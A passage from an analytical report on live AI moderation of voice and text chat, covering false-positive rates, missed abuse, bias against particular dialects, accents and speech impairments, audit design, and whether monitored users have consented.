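Wording may matter at least as much as timing. The first Reddit chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment, and 29 percent of the conversations included hostility. When Foote and colleagues switched to a more casual bot that asked about online behaviour in general, hostility fell to 11 percent of conversations. A smaller share of the people invited agreed to talk to the new bot, so the two groups may have differed in temper. Still, a notice that sounds like an accusation could infuriate someone however quickly it arrives.

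The benefit of speed is much clearer for the targets of abuse. On Nextdoor, scoring comments as people wrote them prevented far more views of abusive comments than waiting for a report did. The two approaches were tested in separate trials that also differed in other ways, including the software and the countries, but waiting for a report gives people time to see the comment.

Nobody seems to have published a trial that tests Pappas's claim directly, though one wouldn't be hard to run. For minor offences that lead only to a notice, a game could randomly assign players to receive the same wording either immediately or half an hour later. It could then compare how often other players report each group over the next month. Using player reports would avoid relying on the classifier to measure its own effect.

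## How often are innocent people flagged, and what does it cost them?

Call of Duty players very rarely break the voice chat rules in any given match, judging by ToxMod's flags. ToxMod flagged 0.0372 percent of the 207 million records that Morrier and colleagues used, each covering one player in one match. When violations are this rare, even a small false positive rate produces a lot of false accusations.

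Suppose those 372 were the only real violations in the million records, and a studio checked the same records with software as good as the voice classifier that Roblox released in 2026, which has 61 percent recall at a 1 percent false positive rate. The software would catch 227 violations and miss 145. It would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 999,628 records, or 9,996. Only about 2 percent of its flags would be correct.

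Better recall would hardly help. According to Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025), the first version of the classifier caught only 30.9 percent of English violations at the same false positive rate. With that version, about 1 percent of flags would be correct, so doubling recall gains the studio one percentage point of precision. Reducing the false positive rate does much more:

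| False positive rate | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 227 | 9,996 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 227 | 1,000 | 19% |
| 0.01% | 227 | 100 | 69% |
| 0.0025% | 227 | 25 | 90% |

The table makes lower false positive rates look better than they would be in practice, because it keeps recall at 61 percent throughout. A studio that lowered the false positive rate by raising the threshold would also catch less abuse.

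### Why the real figure could be much better

The 2 percent is an illustration, not an estimate of ToxMod's precision. ToxMod flagged only 0.0372 percent of records, so its false positive rate would be about 27 times lower than 1 percent even if every flag were wrong.

The calculation also mixes units. Roblox's classifier judges clips of up to 15 seconds, so the more someone talks during a match, the more chances it has to make a mistake. And the base rate comes from ToxMod's own verdicts, which leave out any abuse it missed and include any harmless speech it flagged.

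Roblox reports 68.5 percent precision and 67.9 percent recall for the same classifier in English, again at a 1 percent false positive rate. These numbers can all be true only if about 3 percent of the test clips contained a violation, roughly 80 times the Call of Duty rate. Roblox said the test data for the previous version resembled its real voice traffic. If the new data does too, about two in three English flags on Roblox may be correct.

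Abuse can be even more common. Modulate's *How Rainbow Six® Siege Took Back Its Voice Chat with ToxMod* reports that 37 percent of sessions in Ubisoft's shooting game were toxic before penalties began, and 8 percent two weeks later. At a base rate of 8 percent, the Roblox classifier in the calculation above would have 84 percent precision. An operator therefore can't work out from a supplier's test results alone what share of its own flags will be right. It also needs to know how common abuse is in its own conversations, counted in the same units as the supplier's test.

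Overall accuracy, the share of messages that the software classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. Ubisoft (2025) uses it as the main accuracy indicator in a transparency report for the EU. At the Call of Duty base rate, software that never flagged anyone would be 99.96 percent accurate. Ubisoft also tracks recall, the share of rule-breaking messages that the software catches, which would be zero in this case.

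### Fewer false flags, more missed abuse

An operator can have a second model recheck whatever the first one flags. If the second model keeps 90 percent of the correct flags from the calculation above and clears 99 percent of the wrong ones, 204 correct flags and 100 wrong ones remain. Precision rises from 2 to 67 percent, while recall falls from 61 to 55 percent. A real second model might do worse, because it has to judge the same cases that the first one got wrong.

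Waiting for a second flag before acting also helps. If software has a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging an innocent player in each match, and its mistakes are independent, about 9.6 percent of innocent players will get at least one flag in ten matches, but only 0.4 percent will get two or more.

Waiting for a second flag before muting a player allows more abuse. According to Modulate, about 35 percent of the players flagged in Siege on a given day had two or more serious incidents, and they accounted for 66 percent of all incidents. If the others had one incident each, muting players for the rest of the day after their first flag could prevent at most 48 percent of incidents. Muting them after their second flag could prevent at most 29 percent.

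Ubisoft has since limited ToxMod's monitoring in Siege to players with enough reports or past penalties against them. Abuse is presumably more common in that group, so a larger share of flags will be correct even with the same model. But the software will miss abusive players whose victims never report them.

Raising the threshold can reduce recall much more. Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023), in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, tested ToxBuster, a text classifier developed at Ubisoft. At 99.9 percent precision, it flagged 0.81 percent of the chat lines from Siege, although 32 percent were toxic, so it caught about one toxic line in 40. It caught 2.35 percent of hate and harassment and 0.26 percent of threats, which is practically none because the whole dataset contained only 618 threats. Lowering precision to 90 percent raised recall for hate and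 harassment to 14 percent but did not raise it for threats.

Even that precision depended on toxic lines being unusually common in the chat, because the researchers favoured matches with many messages or with reported players. If 1 percent of lines were toxic, the 90 percent setting would have a precision of about 16 percent, assuming its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

The strict setting was more useful for finding abusive players than for finding abusive messages, because someone who writes many abusive lines needs to be caught only once. Over a week, it flagged 41 percent of the players whom others had reported for their chat. Yang and colleagues still considered ToxBuster unsuitable for fully automated moderation. *Unified Game Moderation* (Yang, Tullo and Rabbany, 2025) describes a later version that identifies an average of 50 players per game per day for behaviour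 that Ubisoft could penalise.

Human review can remove false flags without missing much real abuse, if the reviewers are good and the intervention can wait. But it is expensive. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the month of Call of Duty matches in the Caltech data would have produced about 2.1 million false flags, which would take 35,000 hours to review at a minute each. Reviewers also disagree with each other. Three people labelled every line of the ToxBuster data, and their agreement on the Siege chat was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

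### Where the mistakes come from

Some of that disagreement is about what counts as toxic, so many of the "innocent" people flagged in such tests are borderline cases. Yang and colleagues examined 100 of ToxBuster's false positives and found that only 25 were clearly harmless. Another 42 contained sexual content unrelated to the game, and 21 mentioned racial groups in debatable ways.

Others are flagged for ordinary game talk. Siege players say "let's kill him" when planning an attack, so Modulate had to adjust ToxMod so it wouldn't treat the phrase as a threat. Ubisoft ran the software for four weeks without penalties, which gave the two companies time to find such mistakes before players were punished for them.

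Swearing also leads to false flags. The studio Hi-Rez used Safe Voice, Unity's voice moderation tool, in its shooter Rogue Company. According to Unity, the studio at first let profanity raise a player's toxicity score, but most of the resulting incidents weren't worth acting on. Adjusting the tool to the game's culture cut false positives by 90 percent. Unity doesn't say how much real abuse the new settings missed.

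Insults between friends who are joking are harder to judge, because the same words would be abusive between strangers. GamesBeat's coverage of the Siege project includes the argument that banter can't be reliably told apart from hate speech using a transcript. Tone of voice helps, but friends can sound furious when they are joking. Dialect and accent can cause further errors, which affect some groups more than others.

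Someone who quotes abuse can look like the abuser. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, describe a player who was apparently trying to tell others what someone had called them. The filter masked the insult, and the player found another way to write it. The researchers correctly class this as evading the filter, but the player seems to have been complaining about abuse. A courier who quotes a customer's threat when talking to support or a colleague could run into the same problem.

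Short messages are often ambiguous on their own. "4417" could be a door code or part of a phone number, depending on the question before it. When Yang and colleagues gave ToxBuster the earlier chat from a match, its precision rose from 77 to 82 percent and its recall from 78 to 82 percent. Roblox also built a model that uses the surrounding conversation to detect people sharing or requesting personal information. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 63 to 91 percent, though Roblox made other improvements at the same time.

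Microphones also pick up voices from outside the conversation. In 45 days, Hi-Rez found nearly 3,000 sessions that background noise had spoiled. If a customer's television is playing a violent film, or a brother is shouting in the next room, the software may attribute the words to the customer.

### Words that nobody said

Speech recognition can also produce text that nobody said. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that weren't in the audio, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Of these made-up passages, 38 percent were harmful, for instance because they were violent or included false information about people. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination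 Space Projection* (2026) notes that they were more common in recordings with long pauses.

That means nearly 0.4 percent of clips contained a harmful invention. If only one in ten of those read like a threat or an insult, invented abuse would be about as common per clip as ToxMod's flags were per player and match. The units differ, and most gamers don't have aphasia, so the comparison is more useful for judging the scale of the risk than for estimating the rate in any particular game.

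Later tests used recordings with no speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. In a 2025 study, one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3 percent of the recordings. In *Calm-Whisper* (2025), the same version produced text for 99.97 percent of a set of city noises, compared with 13.52 percent for a different type of recogniser. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that three newer systems transcribed between 25 and 29 percent of noise files as speech, while the researchers' own model did so for 4.5 percent.

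Most of these invented transcriptions would do no harm. Whisper transcribed over half of the city noises as "so", which no well-built classifier would flag. But 8.5 percent of the invented transcriptions were longer than five tokens, which is long enough for an insult. An operator can reduce the risk by checking that someone is speaking before transcribing anything.

It's unclear how much this affects live referees. Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes transcribing voice chat and then classifying the text, though Roblox's public classifier works directly on sound. Roblox doesn't name the speech recognition software it uses.

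### From a wasted second to lost wages

Whether a given precision is good enough depends on what a wrong flag costs. If a correct intervention does an amount of good *B* and a wrong one does an amount of harm *C*, intervening is worthwhile on average when:

precision > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

With 2 percent precision, a correct intervention has to do about 44 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. A private warning might pass that test. If each of the 9,996 wrong warnings in the calculation above took five seconds to read and dismiss, they would waste about 14 hours altogether. They would do more harm if they counted towards a later penalty, or if players learned to ignore warnings.

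A wrongly ended call can leave a courier waiting several minutes outside a locked building and make the next delivery late. The courier may assume that the connection failed and keep trying to call back. Losing the order is worse, because the customer goes without dinner, the restaurant may already have cooked it, and the courier may get less than the full fee for the drive.

A wrong suspension usually does the most harm. A courier suspended from a delivery app for three working days loses more time than nearly 10,000 players combined lose to all those wrong warnings. A suspended gamer loses less, but may be locked out of games and items they have paid for.

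Ubisoft appears to take these differences into account. Its EU report for 2024 lists 15,031 automatic mutes for illegal or harmful speech after reports, and 19,603 bans from a game in the same category, of which Ubisoft processed only 206 automatically. It was less careful in 2018, when *Rainbow Six Siege* automatically suspended players who typed slurs and permanently banned repeat offenders. PC Gamer's *Rainbow Six Siege autobans are being replaced with manual moderation* reports that Ubisoft switched that year to a filter that blocked such messages and flagged them for review.

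### What appeals reveal

There seem to be no publicly documented cases of a courier losing a call or an order because DoorDash's software made a mistake. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a courier can't easily tell a call that the software ended from one that dropped in a lift, and Pereira gives no error rate for calls or chat. Activision gives none in its progress report either. If 1 percent of the 8.3 million penalties in that report were wrong, Activision would have made 83,000 mistakes.

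In 2025, Roblox users in the EU filed 2,755,763 appeals against account suspensions and closures. Roblox reversed 295,591 of those decisions, or about 11 percent, which is roughly 800 a day. It also reversed 25 percent of the content removals that users appealed, and partly reversed another 7 percent.

These figures cover everything on Roblox, including the games and objects that users make and penalties that began with another user's report, so they aren't error rates for live chat moderation. Not every innocent person appeals, and some people appeal penalties they deserved. Roblox also considers how serious the violation was and how the user has behaved, so it may lift a penalty from someone who did break the rules.

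Across the EU, companies overturned about 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Roblox's lower rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is less willing to reverse them.

Roblox decides the typical appeal in under an hour. That is fast enough to limit the damage from a long suspension, but the player may already have missed the rest of the match.

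### What Roblox's text filter let through

Missing abuse can be much worse than flagging an innocent person, especially when the victim is a child. A May 2026 audit by Kaushik and colleagues shows how much a filter can miss. They recorded the public chat in four popular Roblox games during 2024 and 2025 and used software to read the messages off the screen, collecting about 2 million from 105,214 players.

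Roblox had masked at least part of more than 88,000 messages, or about 4 percent. The researchers saw the chat only after filtering, so they couldn't tell how many of the masked words were harmless. If the filter wrongly masked 1 percent of harmless messages, nearly a quarter of the masked messages would be mistakes.

To find harm that got through, the researchers split the chat into blocks of 50 lines and had a large language model flag suspicious ones. They then read 440 of the flagged blocks. Of these, 322 contained unsafe content, including sexual messages, racist abuse, threats, and grooming (building a child's trust in order to exploit them). The other 118 were false alarms.

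In one conversation, a player gave clues about where they were and asked for an address, and the other player later wanted to meet that day. The filter masked only one message. Most of the messages would look innocent on their own, so a filter that judges them one at a time is badly suited to this kind of danger.

Reading whole conversations doesn't eliminate false flags. On 2,000 blocks that people had labelled, the researchers' model had 71 percent recall and 31 percent precision, so more than two in three of its flags were wrong. Human judgement also has limits. Kaushik and colleagues list "HELP IM DYING" as an example of self-harm language, but in a game it may just mean a player's character is about to die.

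The audit doesn't show what share of harmful messages Roblox missed, because the researchers chose conversations to find different kinds of harm, not to estimate how common they were. The recordings also predate the filter that Roblox introduced in March 2026, which may catch more.

Some users in the audit adapted to the filter and got their meaning across after Roblox had masked an earlier attempt. A stricter filter would stop some of them but would also mask more harmless chat. Kaushik and colleagues suggest running slower, more thorough checks only on users whose messages the filter has often masked. This would spare most players, but anyone whose harmless messages it often masks would come under closer scrutiny.

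Roblox should probably accept many false flags for signs of grooming, as long as they go to a trained reviewer and don't trigger an automatic ban. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but a missed case could end with a child giving a stranger their home address, which can't be undone.

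## Whose speech gets flagged more often?

An operator that looks only at a referee's average error rate wouldn't notice if it wrongly flagged some speakers more often than others. For example, a referee that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless speech overall could be flagging 3 percent of harmless speech from a tenth of speakers and about 0.8 percent from everyone else.

Most of the evidence on whose speech gets flagged more often comes from tests of a referee's components, such as speech recognition and text classifiers. The evidence is strongest for Black Americans, whose speech these components often misinterpret. How often these errors lead to muted players or disconnected calls is less certain, because an error in one component doesn't always produce a wrong flag.

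### Who gets misheard

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with Black and white Americans through speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of words spoken) was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in wording don't explain it. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the software got at least half the words wrong in over 20 percent of samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2 percent of samples from white speakers.

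Newer software makes far fewer mistakes, but the gap between Black and white speakers hasn't closed. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Americans reading the same sentences aloud. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine, although in one model the difference from white speakers could have been due to chance. The most accurate model had an error rate of 8.5 percent for Black speakers and 2.8 percent for white speakers. This gap is smaller than the 2020 gap in percentage points but larger as a ratio, though the 2020 figures came from interviews, which are harder to transcribe than reading aloud.

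The evidence on foreign accents is more mixed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing a standard accent in each set with the accent the models understood worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Because the comparison uses the worst-understood accent, it overstates the gap for most people with an accent. When *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) separated ethnicity from first language, only Black native English speakers were clearly understood less well, but the data included too few speakers of many languages to be conclusive.

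The gaps may last partly because developers seldom look for them. Metzger and colleagues found that developers had considered a variety of accents in only 12 of the 61 evaluations they reported. A new version can therefore get much worse at an accent without anyone at the company noticing. In the most extreme case, the error rate rose by 65 percentage points.

Transcription software also adds words that were never spoken, and it does this more for some accents than others. Ginjala and colleagues found that the largest version of Whisper added nearly 10 words per 100 for speakers with Indian accents and about 1 per 100 for speakers with American accents. Most of the additions were repetitions or filler, and only about 9 percent changed the meaning, so an invented insult should be rare. Background noise, which is common when couriers call from a busy street, can also widen the gap in accuracy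 between accents. With moderate noise, the most accurate model's error rate rose from 7.8 to 11.3 percent for Indian accents but didn't rise for Canadian ones.

Speech recognition can make far more errors for people with speech impairments. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria, which makes speech hard to articulate and can result from cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease. Every service had an error rate above 51 percent for severe cases, while the best services had error rates of 1 to 2 percent for mild cases. The recordings came from only eight people, but the difference is too large to dismiss. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) reports that speech recognition also fails more often as stuttering becomes more severe.

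Poor speech recognition can lower or raise the number of flags a group receives. A garbled sentence is more likely to come out as nonsense than as a threat, so a referee may miss more of the abuse from speakers it transcribes poorly. But it may also transcribe an insult and miss the joke that followed, which makes teasing look like abuse. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested four speech recognition systems on conversations between patients and home-care nurses. All four did worse for Black patients, and *Beyond Time Saved*, a later article on AI note-taking in nursing, reports that the gap was widest for emotional and social language.

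### Learning from annotators

Even with a perfect transcript, a system can flag someone who has said nothing offensive. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on these datasets learned the link and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the problem came from the people who had labelled the data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

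Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that one popular toxicity model gave African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as those for standard American English. How many more people get flagged as a result depends on the operator's threshold. If most scores are far below it, almost doubling them may change nothing, but if many are just below it, a lot of harmless speech will be flagged.

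Current language models can also flag a sentence because of a word it contains, even when the word is used harmlessly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is unsafe. The test used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as those that quote a slur to condemn it. The smallest model flagged 52 percent of the sentences that used a reclaimed slur harmlessly. The models flagged between 26 and 61 percent of all the harmless English sentences, depending on the model.

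Those rates don't predict what would happen in ordinary chat, because the sentences are deliberately difficult and the models are mainly meant to check requests to chatbots. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds its own safety systems. But the test suggests that replacing an old classifier with a language model won't by itself protect friends who call each other by a reclaimed slur.

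An audio classifier can learn the same biases from its training labels. Liu and colleagues at Roblox trained theirs on labels from a text classifier, so if the text classifier flagged a dialect too often, the audio model could learn to flag the sound of that dialect too often. They built the English version on a small Whisper model, and in tests by Ginjala and colleagues, the small Whisper had the widest relative gap between ethnic groups of all nine models. Roblox has since added a lot of human-labelled speech, which should help if the labellers understand the dialects.

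### Tone of voice

The argument for analysing tone is that it can prevent people from being wrongly flagged. *Safe Guard* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype referee for social virtual reality, where people meet as avatars and talk aloud. It combines a language model with an analysis of how the speaker sounds, to distinguish a joke between friends from the same words said in anger. The paper reports fewer false positives than with existing approaches.

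Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, tested this more directly by comparing two versions of a toxicity classifier on 1,954 English and Spanish clips. One version could use the sound, and the other had only a transcript. When a clip mentioned a group such as women or Muslims, the version with sound was less likely to flag it wrongly. Correcting transcript errors barely helped, so most of this bias came from the classifier rather than speech recognition.

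However, the version with sound also had the worst balance of precision and recall of the four systems in the study. Bell and colleagues also measured which groups people were talking about, not who was talking. A classifier could stop wrongly flagging speech for containing the word "Muslim" and still misclassify what a speaker with a Pakistani accent says.

Software that looks for particular emotions carries a more obvious risk. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) had people label emotions in 875 tweets. For tweets with many features of African American English, they relied only on Black annotators who knew the dialect. One popular emotion model wrongly detected anger in 60 percent of those tweets, compared with 25 percent of the others. The study used only three such annotators and tweets from 2010 to 2014, and it tested text rather than voices. Still,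 software that employers use to judge an agent's mood from a transcript could make the same mistake.

There is less evidence about how the sound of a person's voice affects flagging. Dysarthria can alter stress, intonation and rhythm, so a model trained on typical voices might misclassify a flat or strained voice as hostile. Someone with hearing loss may speak loudly, and shouting is one of the signs that make ToxMod analyse a conversation more closely. Roblox's classifier has a category for disruptive audio, which a player with vocal tics could plausibly trigger, but Roblox left that category out of its published results.

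Women don't seem to be at a consistent disadvantage. *Emo-bias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that software for recognising emotion in speech was slightly more accurate for women overall. The gap depended largely on how often men and women expressed each emotion in the training data. If most of the angry recordings are of men, for example, a model may learn to associate a deep voice with anger.

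### When small differences add up

Suppose a game mutes anyone who gets three flags in a week. The software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless remarks by speakers of one dialect and 0.2 percent of those by speakers of another. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that an innocent player is muted in a given week is:

| Harmless remarks per week | Wrongly flags 0.1% | Wrongly flags 0.2% |
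|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 32% |

Hardly any quiet players in either group lose their voice chat. Out of 1,000 talkative players in each group, the software mutes about 80 in the first and 323 in the second, even though both groups' error rates would look tiny in a report. An operator could reduce the difference by counting flags per hour of speech instead of per week.

In practice the software's mistakes wouldn't be independent, so players who often use a word that it gets wrong will receive most of the flags.

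The choice of whom to monitor can cause one group to be flagged more often even if the software treats everyone alike. Suppose two groups of players are equally abusive, but one gets reported twice as often because other players dislike its accent. If the studio monitors only players who have been reported, it will monitor about twice as many people in that group and flag about twice as many, rightly and wrongly. Ubisoft also considers past penalties when choosing whom to monitor in Rainbow Six Siege, so a wrong penalty could lead to more monitoring and then to more wrong penalties. The Caltech rule also uses recent reports, but it selects some players because there is little data on them, which should weaken the cycle.

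### Languages that the software understands badly

Roblox publishes test results by language for the latest version of its voice classifier. Roblox set a separate threshold for each language so that the classifier would wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless clips in each, but recall still varied greatly. The last column below isn't in Roblox's results but follows from the other figures.

| Language | Recall | Precision | Implied share of test clips with abuse |
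|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 75% | 95% | 20% |
| English | 68% | 69% | 3% |
| Spanish | 60% | 69% | 4% |
| Russian | 38% | 89% | 17% |
| Arabic | 30% | 80% | 11% |
| Czech | 30% | 67% | 6% |

If an English speaker and a Czech speaker are equally abusive, the English speaker is more than twice as likely to be flagged for a given remark. This favours abusive Czech speakers but does not help innocent ones, who face the same 1 percent false positive rate as everyone else. The main harm to innocent Czech speakers is weaker protection, because abuse in Czech is likely to go unflagged and the people who understand it are mostly other Czech speakers.

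Precision is a poor guide to how well the classifier works in a given language. It missed more than 60 percent of the abuse in the Russian test clips, and its precision there was 89 percent only because abuse was so common in them. Recall, the share of abuse that the classifier catches, is below 40 percent in 12 of the 30 languages that Roblox covers.

Training data must explain part of this, since Roblox focused on English first, but it can't explain all of it, because Polish does better than English. Larger models may not close the gap. Sabadin and colleagues tested how often guard models missed hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing. Moving to a larger model in the same family lowered the miss rate from 15 to 9 percent in English, but raised it from 50 to 63 percent in Arabic and from 72 to 77 percent in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

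Modulate's accounts of ToxMod's languages don't include a comparable table. Modulate announced the wider coverage in *ToxMod Now Fights Voice Chat Toxicity In 18 Different Languages* (2023) and promised players who speak any of the 18 "the same level of protection". But its *Making ToxMod Multilingual* acknowledges that English has the most extensive support. Modulate chooses which languages to add first based on customer demand, and it can research, test and launch a new one in as little as two weeks. Fluent speakers check the transcripts and scores before launch. Still, the promise of equal protection is hard to believe without figures, given how much Roblox's results vary.

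Players also can't tell from a supplier's list of languages which ones a particular game monitors. ToxMod could detect Korean in 2023, but Activision left out the Asia-Pacific region when it extended voice moderation in Call of Duty that November. In October 2024, voice moderation still covered only English, Spanish and Portuguese, according to Digital Trends, although Activision was already moderating text in Korean, Japanese and Arabic. Activision could therefore block an insult typed in Korean but miss the same insult when spoken.

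### Human judges are biased too

Turning off a biased referee would still leave people treated unequally, because women and minorities are frequent targets of abuse. Studios once wanted to disguise female players' voices for this reason. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 20 million messages on the livestreaming site Twitch. Of the messages it labelled toxic, 18 percent contained discrimination based on things like race, gender or disability. These were typed comments from viewers, so they are only a rough guide to voice chat between players. Human moderators also miss many incidents. Xu and colleagues cite research that found moderators dealt with only 24 percent of them in social virtual reality.

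The moderators who do step in bring their own prejudices. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sap's team in which annotators who scored higher on a measure of racism tended to judge anti-Black remarks less harshly and to rate African American English itself as toxic. A moderator like that would punish Black players for their ordinary speech and ignore abuse aimed at them. Player reports can reflect similar prejudice, and nobody screens players before they file one.

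Few studies directly compare human and machine bias. Dorn and colleagues come closest, finding that swearing and similar features of African American English influenced the emotion models and the annotators who didn't speak the dialect more than they influenced the annotators who did. This suggests that the models were biased in much the same way as outsiders. If so, review by outsiders would do little to correct the bias, but reviewers who know the dialect might correct it.

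In a test on only 100 messages, Fuchs and colleagues found that their model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect). This doesn't show that the model is fair, because it could have the same biases as the raters. Sabadin and colleagues compared guard models with native speakers at separating hateful sentences from harmless ones that resemble them. The native speakers usually did better, scoring 0.99 in English against 0.87 for the best model, where 0.5 is chance. But in French, the native speakers labelled 55 percent of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful, and all three guard models did at least as well as they did.

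None of these studies compares a live voice referee with human moderators on the same recordings. An operator could do this by giving both the same clips from speakers who have stated their ethnicity, first language and any speech impairment, then asking people from each group to judge the results. Without such a test, a claim that AI is more or less fair than human moderators is mostly guesswork.

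### What an audit should publish

An adequate audit would use the operator's actual threshold and report both the false positive rate and the share of abuse missed for each group. An audit that reports only false positives can make the worst-served groups appear well served. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the larger model from the same family wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences in Latin-alphabet Hindi than in any other language, but only because it was so poor at interpreting it.

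The audit should also say who labelled the speech and how many clips came from each group. Small samples produce gaps between groups by chance. If software has the same 10 percent error rate for ten groups, and the auditor tests 100 clips from each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about 9 percentage points on average. Sabadin and colleagues recommend about 200 cases per group to distinguish an error rate of 20 percent from one of 10 percent.

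Live referees need much larger tests because their false positive rates should be far lower. By a standard calculation, reliably telling a false positive rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent takes about 23,500 harmless clips from each group. At 15 seconds a clip, that is just under 100 hours of speech per group. Roblox has already had people label 29,000 hours for training, so a large operator can afford the labelling.

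To detect whether a studio monitors one group more than another, the audit would need to count wrong penalties per 1,000 hours that each group spends talking, including hours the software didn't monitor. Error rates alone wouldn't reveal this difference.

It isn't clear that any operator of a live voice referee has published error rates by accent, dialect, gender or disability. Roblox's table breaks its figures down only by language, so a single English figure includes speakers from Glasgow, Lagos and Atlanta. The figures are also for the version that Roblox shares publicly, which may differ from the one it runs. Modulate's *Ethics* says the company routinely tests its models to make sure they aren't more likely to flag some demographic groups for the same behaviour, but it gives no results. It also admits that the company's data probably doesn't yet cover the full range of voices. It invites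 people whose voices the software handles badly to email the company, but someone whose call was cut off is unlikely to know that their accent was the reason.

Companies may not volunteer such figures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with what companies disclose. It lists the racial gap in speech recognition as a risk that providers didn't disclose adequately before or after the 2020 study.

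Operators can reasonably object that they often don't know who is speaking, and that guessing every player's ethnicity from their voice would be a serious intrusion. They could instead pay people who describe their own background to play or make calls as usual, and test the software on those recordings. Modulate already hires voice actors for some of its data, but an actor reading a script may sound quite different from a tired player who is losing.

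## Have the people talking agreed to be monitored?

Operators usually get permission to monitor conversations from terms that users accept when they sign up. This is weak evidence of consent, because few people read the terms and the first monitored call may come months later. Real consent to a live referee would need four things:

- Everyone in the conversation knows beforehand that software will analyse it and what the software can do.
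- Anyone who objects has a usable alternative.
- Every speaker agrees, including people who aren't the operator's customers.
- The operator doesn't later use the speech for something the speakers didn't agree to.

A notice such as "this call may be recorded" meets only part of the first condition, because it doesn't tell callers that software may judge the call as it happens or end it.

### Recording as the price of a ride

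Drivers for Hitch, DiDi's carpooling service in China, allegedly murdered two women passengers in May and August 2018. DiDi responded in September by making audio recording compulsory on ordinary rides. The driver's phone recorded the whole trip, and passengers had to authorise this before calling a car, according to Sixth Tone's *Didi Customers Say Compulsory Audio Recording Violates Privacy*. The feature recorded conversations but didn't referee them live, though it raised the same problem of consent.

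DiDi had asked about the idea four months earlier on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Many of the most popular replies approved of recording every trip, as long as the driver and passenger both agreed and DiDi protected the data. DiDi then asked both to agree, but it refused rides to passengers who wouldn't. It could have offered a real choice, as it had in July when it tested video recording in 20 cities and asked passengers whether they wanted it.

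DiDi set stricter limits on later use of recordings. Dai reports that DiDi was due to delete them after seven days if nobody complained, and that staff could listen only to resolve a complaint against a driver, and only with the passenger's approval. The driver's approval was not required. By 2019, DiDi was telling TechNode that staff needed authorisation from both the driver and the passenger.

When DiDi relaunched Hitch in late 2019, it made recording compulsory only on rides over 30 kilometres. Some passengers in Beijing still refused to authorise it because they feared someone would eavesdrop on them.

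In Australia and New Zealand, recording is optional on DiDi trips, and riders don't find out whether their driver is doing it. DiDi advises people who don't want to be recorded to cancel and request another ride, but the next driver may be recording too.

### When refusing costs too much

Turning off voice chat puts a player at a disadvantage, but it is a better alternative than DiDi gave its passengers in China. Roblox doesn't offer voice chat without recording, and it also uses the recordings to train its detection systems. Players can't accept the moderation and refuse the training, though they can ask Roblox to delete their recordings afterwards, with some exceptions for safety.

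A call-centre agent can't easily refuse to be monitored. The customer can hang up, but may then have no practical way to dispute a bill. Even if both have heard the same notice, neither has much choice about being monitored.

Prisoners have little choice about being monitored. Securus Technologies, which runs prison phone lines, has trained AI models on years of prisoners' calls and messages. According to Scripps News, the company's president, Kevin Elder, told MIT Technology Review that the software can monitor communications in real time and detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". If staff act on a flag before the call ends, the system is refereeing a live conversation.

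Futurism reports that Securus trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas state prisons, and that people at both ends of a prison call get a notice. But Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* argues that prisoners probably don't know their calls could train an AI model, and that the phone is often their only way to talk to their families. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, objects that Securus charges prisoners for calls while collecting their data.

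A prisoner's mother hasn't been convicted of anything. She can accept the monitoring or not speak to her son.

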